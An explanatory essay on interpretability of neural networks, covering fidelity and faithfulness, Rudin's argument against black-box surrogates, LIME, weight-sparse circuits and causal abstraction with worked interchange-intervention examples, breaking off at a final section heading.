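# Fidelity and abstraction in interpreting AI systems, and why interpretations are approximations

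## What interpreting a neural network involves

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets these numbers. It runs the program on many examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the outputs. Today's chatbots, image classifiers and protein-structure predictors are neural networks. Their developers design the training process, but they generally cannot explain how the trained network gets from a particular input to its output.

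Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work. An interpretation is a description of a network, or of one thing the network does, that is short enough for someone to use. It has to leave out most of what is in the network. Researchers disagree about whether a short description of a long computation must therefore be false somewhere or can be true about the parts it covers.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares interpreting a neural network to taking apart an unfamiliar engine. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. They need to test because networks often do a task differently from how a person would. For example, researchers understood only in retrospect that one small network had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with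 a method based on Fourier transforms.

### The parts of a network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model outputs "Austin". A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

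A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the results of the previous one. Each weight in the network is a number, fixed by training, that sets how strongly one quantity affects another. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input, so replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in a prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

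A neuron is a unit that produces one activation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are weights, $b$ is another number that training sets, and $f$ might be the rule "replace anything negative with zero". The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. If that token was "Austin", a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

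None of these parts is labelled "Texas", so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to stand for one concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, and that the weights link features into circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is thought to produce one behaviour. In the Dallas case, the proposed circuit runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which act together with features for "capital" on features that make the output "Austin" more likely.

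Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could not identify anything that all three have in common. The leading hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A layer of $n$ neurons can have only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can have exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little confusion.

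### Exact numbers, and too many of them

Nothing in this arithmetic is secret from a researcher who has the weights. Such a researcher can compute every activation for any input, repeat the run with identical results, and change any number along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. Other sciences have to make do with imprecise instruments. Interpretability has observations that are "exactly precise", and understanding is still missing. Their comparison is with a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. (Such a physicist would still need a separate account of why it rains.)

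Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the gap using three levels of analysis that David Marr set out in 1982 for any machine that processes information. In a neural network, the implementation level is the multiplication and addition. The algorithmic level is the procedure this arithmetic carries out, such as "find the state, then find its capital". The computational level is the goal the procedure serves. Researchers know essentially all of the implementation level, but this has not given them knowledge of the other two.

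A large part of the difficulty is the quantity of numbers involved. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) ranks it as the largest open model in the world. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it has the dimensions listed in the earlier model's data sheet, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which gives 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers. All but one of the layers contain 896 "experts", blocks with 3,072 neurons each, and the network runs 16 experts per layer for each token. The experts alone contain about 250 million neurons, compared with around 10,000 in all of InceptionV1. A single token produces about 4.5 million expert activations, so a text that fills the model's window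 of about a million tokens produces more activations than the model has weights.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) described a strict standard of transparency under which a person should be able to use the input and the weights to step through every calculation behind a prediction "in reasonable time". Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its weights on each token, so a person doing one multiplication per second nonstop would need about 3,300 years to work out one token. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought human limits allowed it to vary by only several orders of magnitude, and 3,300 years is seven orders of magnitude longer than an hour. Even after finishing the calculation, the person would have the output but no explanation of it.

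Accuracy alone is easy to achieve. A printout of all the weights would be a perfectly accurate description of the network, but nobody could do anything with it. The hard part is shortening the description and then finding out what was lost.

### What an interpretation can match

Fidelity is how closely an interpretation matches the network. The match can be in outputs, internal states or the effects of interventions, and an interpretation that scores high on one may not score high on another.

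One hypothesis about how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to the state capital, Austin, is that it represents Texas as an intermediate step. The simplest test looks only at outputs. The hypothesis predicts "Austin" for Dallas and "Sacramento" for Oakland, and both predictions are correct. But a rival hypothesis, that the model has memorised a list of cities and capitals and never represents the state, predicts the same two words. Further prompts can't distinguish the hypotheses as long as they make the same predictions about outputs. Researchers therefore also care about faithfulness, which is fidelity to the process that produces the output as well as to the output itself.

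Comparing internal states gets closer to the process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness this way. An explanation assigns an intermediate state $s_i$ to each layer $i$, and it is faithful to the extent that these states closely match the network's actual activations $x_i$ over some set of inputs.

Lindsey and colleagues built a "replacement model" that substitutes 30 million features for the original neurons. The method is related to the sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The rebuilt activations did not quite equal the originals, so for each prompt the researchers added uninterpretable "error nodes" that carry the difference. These nodes guarantee that the replacement model matches the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. A more informative measure is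 how much the error nodes contribute to the output.

An interpretation can closely match a network's internal states and still be wrong about what produces the output, because a pattern can be present in a network without affecting anything. Texas features might become active simply because Dallas is in Texas, while the answer comes from a memorised pair. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following earlier work by Harding, therefore require more than a correlation to count a pattern of activations as representing something. The network has to use the information, so that removing it makes performance worse. It must also be possible to make the network misrepresent something, and make the corresponding mistake, by inserting the pattern where it does not belong.

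Both of those are interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes the effect. The simplest kind is deletion. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes an experiment on a network that classifies photographs by scene. Setting a single "snow" unit to zero cut the network's accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%.

Lindsey and colleagues clamped groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku to a negative multiple of their original values. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt. The model output "Sacramento" even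 though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, a result that the pure memorisation hypothesis gives no reason to expect.

This is good evidence for the Texas step, better than the other two tests could supply, but it has limits. Some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others, notably those that inserted something other than a US state. Part of the agreement between prediction and result was automatic, because the researchers' technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer cannot disagree with the prediction. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the effects on the model's outputs.

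Any of these scores also depends on which inputs researchers try and how much error they allow in a match. On allowable error, Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim from Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision.

### Omission and distortion

A road map can omit a detail, which gives readers no information about it, or distort it, which gives them false information. Leaving out the trees beside a road is an omission. The map has no symbol for trees, so their absence is not an error, and no reader concludes that the road is treeless. Drawing a gentle bend as a straight line is a distortion, because the map shows the shape of the road incorrectly.

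The same difference appears with a single number. Suppose a weight is 0.4137. Saying that it lies between 0.4 and 0.5 is true but less informative than giving the full figure. Saying that it equals 0.4 is about as informative as giving the range but is, strictly speaking, false. People would call either statement an approximation.

The Dallas study has examples of both. Lindsey and colleagues pruned their diagrams of features and connections down to the parts that contributed most to the output, merged related features by hand, and did not explain the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens. They report gaining satisfying insight from the diagrams for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These are all omissions. They also warn of a worse problem,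 which they call mechanistic unfaithfulness. A diagram may predict an indirect effect, running through several features in turn, that does not exist in the underlying model, so a reader who trusted that part of the diagram would believe something false.

In practice, an omission easily becomes a distortion, and the difference can depend on how the claim is worded. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model's two-step route to Austin through Texas coexists with a shortcut. It is therefore true but incomplete to say that the model goes through Texas, and false to say that it gets to Austin only that way. Similarly, a pruned diagram merely leaves things out if it is read as a partial list of the contributions to an output. But if someone adds up the remaining contributions and presents the total as the model's output, the total will usually be wrong.

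"Every interpretation is an approximation" can mean that every interpretation leaves something out, or that every interpretation gets something wrong. Hardly anyone would dispute the first claim, since a description that left nothing out would reproduce the whole network. The second claim is much stronger and does not follow from the first. Much of the disagreement about interpretability depends on which claim a speaker means, and on whether an interpretation can be shortened by omitting details without introducing errors.

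Some researchers argue that any explanation simple enough to read must be wrong about the network somewhere. Defenders of causal abstraction, a relation in which changes to a simple model and the matching changes to the network have matching effects, answer that a higher-level account can be exactly right at its own level. Others doubt that a higher-level account is needed and hold that the network's neurons are the right level of description. Some researchers take a more quantitative approach and judge an explanation by its length and error instead of calling it true or false. Still others judge it by its usefulness, an idea found earlier in Lipton's remark that a diagnosis model can help its user by pointing to similar cases, even if this doesn't explain how the model works internally.

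## The argument that any readable explanation must be wrong somewhere

The best-known version of this argument comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She was writing about software that influences decisions on bail, parole and medical care. Much of it is a black box, which means that people cannot follow how it works, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. A common remedy is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box, and to read the surrogate instead. Rudin's verdict is blunt: "Explanations must be wrong." Her reasoning runs as follows:

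1. An explanation, in this sense, is a second model that takes the same inputs as the black box and that people can read.
2. If it matched what the black box computes on every input, it would be the black box in readable form, and nobody would need the original.
3. People keep the original because no readable model does the same job.
4. So the explanation differs from the black box on some inputs, and there it is false.

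(Rudin leaves the third step unstated, but the conclusion needs it.)

If a surrogate agrees with a bail model on 90% of defendants, at least one defendant in ten gets a false account of the decision. Real surrogates may do worse. *SIDEs* (2024), by the philosopher Emily Sullivan, cites a test of popular explanation methods in which the best one only approached 85% agreement with the black box. The errors may also cluster. If one defendant in ten is under 21, a surrogate could be wrong about every one of them and still agree with the model on 90% of defendants.

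Anyone who can run both models can find the cases where their outputs differ. Rudin thinks the more important problem is that a surrogate can match the original model's outputs without giving the right reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate that used race could then reproduce COMPAS's scores well but misrepresent how COMPAS computes them. She proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

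### Shorter without being wrong

A description can be shorter than a network and still match it on every input if the network has redundant parts. Take a network of three neurons whose inputs always lie between 0 and 1:

$$y = 2\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + 3\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + 4\max(0,\,x_1-2)$$

The first two neurons compute the same thing, and the third always outputs zero. So $y = 5\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$ is a third of the length of the original and gives every output exactly. It doesn't show that deleting the original's first neuron would cut the output by two fifths, because no part of it corresponds to that neuron alone. But leaving out the effect of this kind of intervention doesn't make anything in the formula false.

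Trained networks have redundancy in the form of both unused and duplicate parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report that their training method left many dead neurons, and that in a few cases they merged parts that seemed to be duplicates and rescaled the result. They caution against merging carelessly, because near-duplicates may differ in ways that matter.

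Rudin could accept all this. The one-neuron formula is a readable model, so by her second step we should use it in place of the original. Her argument therefore shows that a surrogate is either wrong somewhere or good enough to replace the black box. Either outcome gives a court reason to look for a simple model. However, the conclusion that any readable explanation must be wrong somewhere follows only if no readable model matches the network. That is plausible for networks with billions of weights, but it depends on the network and doesn't follow from the meaning of "simpler".

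The argument also applies only to explanations that produce an output for every input. A statement like "This model ignores the applicant's postcode" can be exactly true without specifying what the model outputs. Defenders of causal abstraction claim that whole higher-level models can be exactly true as well.

### Two earlier statements of the trade-off

The conflict between completeness and readability was familiar long before Rudin. Bonini's paradox is named after Charles Bonini, a Stanford business professor who in 1963 published a simulation of decision-making in a firm. In 1971, John Dutton and William Starbuck described the paradox as follows. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. This concerns only omission, and an incomplete model need not contain anything false. The poet Paul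 Valéry had made a stronger claim in 1942, that whatever is simple is false and whatever is not simple is unusable.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned the trade-off into a quantity that a computer can minimise. Their method, LIME, was an early and influential way of building surrogates. It explains one prediction at a time by finding the explanation $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

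$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the input whose prediction needs explaining, and $g$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of readable models, such as short weighted sums. The term $\pi_x$ weights other inputs by their similarity to $x$. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the disagreement between $f$ and $g$ as the sum of squared differences between their outputs on many inputs, using those weights. $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero if $g$ uses at most a fixed number of words and infinite otherwise.

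To explain why a classifier labelled a message in a certain way, LIME deletes random words from the message, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The fit only has to be good near the original message. Similarly, the line $2z - 1$ approximates the curve $z^2$ well near $z = 1$ but poorly farther away. At $z = 1.1$ the line gives 1.20 and the curve gives 1.21, while at $z = 3$ they give 5 and 9.

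Ribeiro and colleagues conceded from the start that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete model. They also showed that an imperfect explanation can reveal a problem that the model's accuracy score does not. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The training data confirmed that something was wrong, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

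LIME can also mislead, because a straight line fits badly where the black box's decision boundary curves. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a blog post on AI assurance, describes a hypothetical medical model in which two test results matter only in combination with the patient's age. If LIME's samples do not cover that combination well, its explanation will miss the interaction but look just as clear. According to the post, people rarely measure the gap between explanation and model in practice, and LIME's usual bar chart does not show it, although Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating it and reporting the estimate to users.

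### What a close match can leave out

A high fidelity score is an average, and the small part that a surrogate misses may be the part someone cares about. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how well a straight-line surrogate $g$ can reproduce the outputs of a network $f$, using what he calls the linearity score:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

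The numerator is the average squared gap between the network's outputs and the surrogate's, and the denominator is how much the network's outputs vary. A score of 1 means the surrogate matches the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the network's average output. The same kind of score, $R^2$, can measure how well any model predicts the real data.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network closely, with a linearity score of 0.92. But it predicted the actual costs with an $R^2$ of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate therefore missed the behaviour that made the network more accurate than the linear model.

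How much this counts against surrogates depends on their purpose. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, Bewley revives Zhou's 2004 argument that wherever a black box makes a mistake, its surrogate can copy the mistake or correct it, but not both. Someone who wants to understand the black box should want the mistakes copied, so poor predictions of the data are not in themselves a fault. A surrogate that predicts better than the black box may even hide the black box's limitations.

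Eshbaugh's numbers therefore show that his surrogate doesn't help explain why the network beats a linear model, but not that it was a bad description of the network's outputs overall. The drop below 0.78 probably reflects something particular to this network or this fit, because if a network had learned the true pattern in the data, the best straight line through its outputs would also be the best straight line through the data. The gap between 0.67 and 0.87 is harder to attribute to this network or fit, since no straight line fitted to these data is likely to close it.

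### A terabyte in a paragraph

Rudin was mostly concerned with models that use a table of facts about a person. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott apply a similar argument to large language models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. They suggest that if a model could be compressed that much, it could probably have been far smaller in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

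They worry about safety because compression keeps the general pattern but loses the edge cases, where dangerous behaviour is often found. One of their examples is a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

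This is a strong argument against expecting one paragraph to explain a whole model. It is weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour, because a model can take terabytes to store even if each of its many mechanisms is simple. Hinton's remark has the same limit. Even if nobody could write down rules for recognising pedestrians, people might still be able to describe the rules a network has learned, since there may be many rules that are each understandable.

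Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down. Meteorologists do not track every molecule, and psychologists do not add up neurons. The counterpart for AI is representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Models often keep much the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott take this to show that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. It is also evidence of redundancy, which is what makes it possible for a shorter description to be right. But a top-down account is also a compression. A pattern that tracks honesty in most conversations may fail to track it in unusual ones, so the objection about edge cases applies to their proposal too.

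### Deliberate falsehoods in science

Some philosophers accept that explanations of this kind are false but deny that this makes them bad. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends LIME and similar methods against what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, a surrogate offers a made-up story about the black box, because it uses a very different procedure and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher replies that scientific models routinely misrepresent what they model and still help people understand it. He draws on work by Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and others on idealizations, distortions that scientists introduce on purpose.

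The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It assumes that the particles never interact, though real ones do. At low pressure and high temperature the interactions make almost no difference, so a student can learn from the false assumption which factors matter. Physicists can check this by adding correction terms to the equation, which contribute almost nothing under those conditions. At high pressure the law fails, and physicists use a different one.

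Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but she asks when a distortion is acceptable. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that pollution from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while they let pollution from farms spread much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's account of idealization, in which a good idealization distorts only things that make no difference to the outcome. She finds that the leading explanation methods, including LIME, often fail this test.

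Rudin's race example also fails this test. A defendant or a judge would want to know whether COMPAS uses race, so a surrogate that gets this wrong has distorted something that makes a difference. The philosophers' reply therefore justifies only some false explanations, and identifying which ones takes evidence about the original model. For the gas law, that evidence came from a more accurate theory. For a neural network, researchers have the exact weights and can look for the evidence by experiment, but a good score for matching outputs does not provide it.

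### Models built to be readable

Rudin's answer is to train models that people can read instead of explaining black boxes. Three if-then rules based only on a person's age and number of past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, she found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and that being able to read the model helped her team correct errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey she wrote with colleagues, repeats her conclusion that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

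Rudin made her claim mainly about data with meaningful columns, like age or income. Language is a harder test. In a study OpenAI published in November 2025, Gao and colleagues trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron would have few enough connections for a person to follow. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, which left about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. To test a circuit, they froze everything outside it at its average activation. A circuit passed if its loss on the task was at most 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

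At any given loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in an ordinary model of similar ability. The one for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the string. Deleting the few nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

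A second circuit led to a prediction that the researchers could not have made from the task alone. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If that is right, a long enough list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The model with nothing removed made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. These mistakes are better evidence for the explanation than the task scores, because the researchers found the circuit using only the task examples.

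Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, roughly 100,000 times as many. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, lists both problems as unsolved. Rudin calls the trade-off between ability and readability a myth for structured data, but for language the trade-off is steep, at least with current methods.

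Sparse training does not fully escape her original objection either, because a pruned circuit is itself a stand-in for the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on short English stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. The result on the third was weaker and less consistent. He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, which used "he" and "she".

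Another of Drori's tests used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can predict the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second, and the two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. In those cases the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those found a circuit that used the second rule and failed when the genders matched. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. He also replaced deleted activations with zero, whereas OpenAI used their averages, and he suspects that averages might have given more faithful circuits.

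In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights rather than pruned circuits. They deleted one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in OpenAI's sparse model and about 10% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in these models still have no short description that passes the test.

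Whether the model is sparse from the start also matters. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined image models that had most of their weights removed after training. Their circuits contained fewer weights only because the whole model did, and they took up at least as large a share of the remaining weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a gentler method that retrains an existing language model to use fewer attention connections while keeping its performance. The retrained model's connections resembled the original's more than chance would predict, but only to a limited degree, and some of the computation had moved to new pathways. A company could use the retrained model instead of the original, as Rudin would recommend. If it keeps using the original and studies the sparse version to understand it, it is again relying on a surrogate.

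## The view that a higher-level account can be exactly right

Rudin's argument is about explanations that try to reproduce a network's outputs. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their collaborators, the main defenders of causal abstraction, judge explanations by interventions instead. In their view, an account can drop almost every detail of a network and still be exactly true at its own level.

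*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory and compares two descriptions of a computer. One follows the hardware bit by bit, and the other lists the assembly code, the basic instructions that the hardware carries out. The assembly code is less detailed but fully precise. Extra detail can even make an explanation worse. In an example the paper takes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet, so "red" is the better explanation.

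The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives causal abstraction as the formal test of whether a description such as "this head implements copying" is correct.

### Matching interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for computing each variable from others. A neural network fits this definition, with a variable for each neuron, and so does a three-line program. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and everything that depends on that variable changes accordingly.

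To compare a network $\mathcal{L}$ with a simpler account $\mathcal{H}$, researchers need an alignment. An alignment pairs each variable in the account with a group of neurons and includes a map that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Neurons that belong to no group simply drop out of the account. Let $\tau$ be the map that translates a full state of the network into a state of the account, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on the network into interventions on the account. The account is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

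$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the state of the network after intervention $i$. On the left, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention and runs the account. This is called a commuting condition because translating and intervening must give the same result in either order. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that when the condition holds, the two models give the same results for what would happen under each of these interventions as well as for what does happen.

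Many states of the network can correspond to one state of the account. The account can leave out the differences between those states without distorting anything, because the commuting condition ensures that the differences never affect what the account includes.

Setting neurons to arbitrary values could put a network into states it never reaches in normal use, so researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on a "source" input and record the activations of the group of neurons they are testing. Then they run it on a "base" input, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones. They make the matching swap in the higher-level account and check whether its output matches the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the outputs match.

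### A worked example

Suppose a network takes three whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 0 to 3, and is supposed to add them. One hidden unit, $h$, holds the sum of $x$ and $y$ but cannot exceed 5:

$$h = \min(x+y,\,5), \qquad \text{output} = h + z$$

A researcher proposes the account "add $x$ and $y$, then add $z$". This account has one intermediate variable, $S = x+y$, which the researcher aligns with $h$.

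With $(1,2,3)$ as the base and $(3,1,0)$ as the source, the source run gives $h = 4$. Swapping that value into the base run makes the network output $4+3=7$. The account also has $S=4$ for the source and predicts 7. But if the source is $(3,3,0)$, the network has $h=5$ and outputs 8, while the account has $S=6$ and predicts 9.

For any base $(x,y,z)$ and source $(x',y',z')$, the two results are

$$\text{network: } \min(x'+y',\,5)+z \qquad\qquad \text{account: } x'+y'+z$$

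They differ only when $x'+y'$ is more than 5, which requires the swapped-in pair to be $(3,3)$. There are $4 \times 4 = 16$ possible pairs, so

$$\text{interchange intervention accuracy} = \frac{15}{16} = 93.75\%$$

The researcher can correct the account to "add $x$ and $y$, cap the sum at 5, then add $z$". Now $S=\min(x+y,5)$, and the account predicts $\min(x'+y',5)+z$, the same as the network. The corrected account is exact, with an accuracy of $16/16 = 100\%$, but it has an extra clause.

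The account still leaves out which inputs produced the sum. The pairs $(0,3)$, $(1,2)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,0)$ all give $S=3$, and the account doesn't distinguish between them after the addition. The rest of the network doesn't either, so this omission doesn't lead to false conclusions.

As with the Dallas prompt, outputs alone are not enough to tell which account is right. The rival account "add $y$ and $z$, then add $x$" gives the same output as the researcher's original account on all 64 inputs. But if its intermediate variable $y+z$ is aligned with $h$, it predicts $x+y'+z'$ after a swap, which agrees with the network for only about 17% of the 1,024 combinations of the five numbers involved.

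### Exact accounts of real networks

Geiger's group has often used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to work this way. They then checked all the relevant swaps by computer, including 531,441 that replaced both intermediate results at once, and found that the account was exact.

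Trained networks are harder because they tend to spread information across neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$", where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

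and it outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2$ exceeds 1.8. This is correct for all four inputs. Suppose a researcher aligns $h_1$ with $x_1$ and $h_2$ with $x_2$, and swaps $h_1$ from the source $(1,1)$ into the base $(0,1)$. The account predicts "true", since both inputs should now be true. But the network has $h_1+h_2 = 0.60+0.94 = 1.54$ and outputs "false".

The account is fine, but the alignment is wrong because the hidden units contain the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the network gives the predicted answer every time.

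Their method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations automatically. It leaves the network and the account unchanged and adjusts a rotation $R$ until swaps along the rotated axes have the predicted effects. The score is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^{k+1}} \sum_{b,\,s_1,\dots,s_k \in I} \Big[\,\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{R,\,s_1,\dots,s_k}(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{s_1,\dots,s_k}\big(\tau(b)\big)\Big]$$

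Here $I$ is the set of inputs, $b$ is the base, and $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the sources for the $k$ variables being swapped. The subscripts on $\mathcal{L}$ and $\mathcal{H}$ denote these swaps. The square bracket equals 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The capped adder has 64 inputs and one variable to swap, so there are $64^2 = 4{,}096$ swaps. The original account gets 3,840 of them right, which is 93.75% again.

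On a network trained to do hierarchical equality, the best rotation reached 100% in the first layer. Without rotation, the best alignments tested reached 60% and 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. A rival account, in which the network stores the identity of the first object, scored no better than guessing.

They also found a perfect score in a language model. They had trained BERT, an early model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The account had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. But the activations for the first variable split almost perfectly into separate records of the two words, so BERT seemed to be storing the words rather than the relation between them. The account had predicted the effects of the swaps correctly,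 but a reader could easily have concluded from it that BERT stored the relation. The same attempt at splitting failed in the equality network, which is better evidence that the network stores whether a pair matches.

Unlike Rudin's surrogates, an exact account can cover just one of a language model's many tasks, so it doesn't have to be able to replace the model. But the perfect scores came from narrow tasks, and the researchers say perfect abstraction is unlikely in networks trained on complex real-world tasks. The result also depends on limiting the alignment to simple maps such as rotations, because the test would be meaningless if any map were allowed.

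### Grading an account that is almost right

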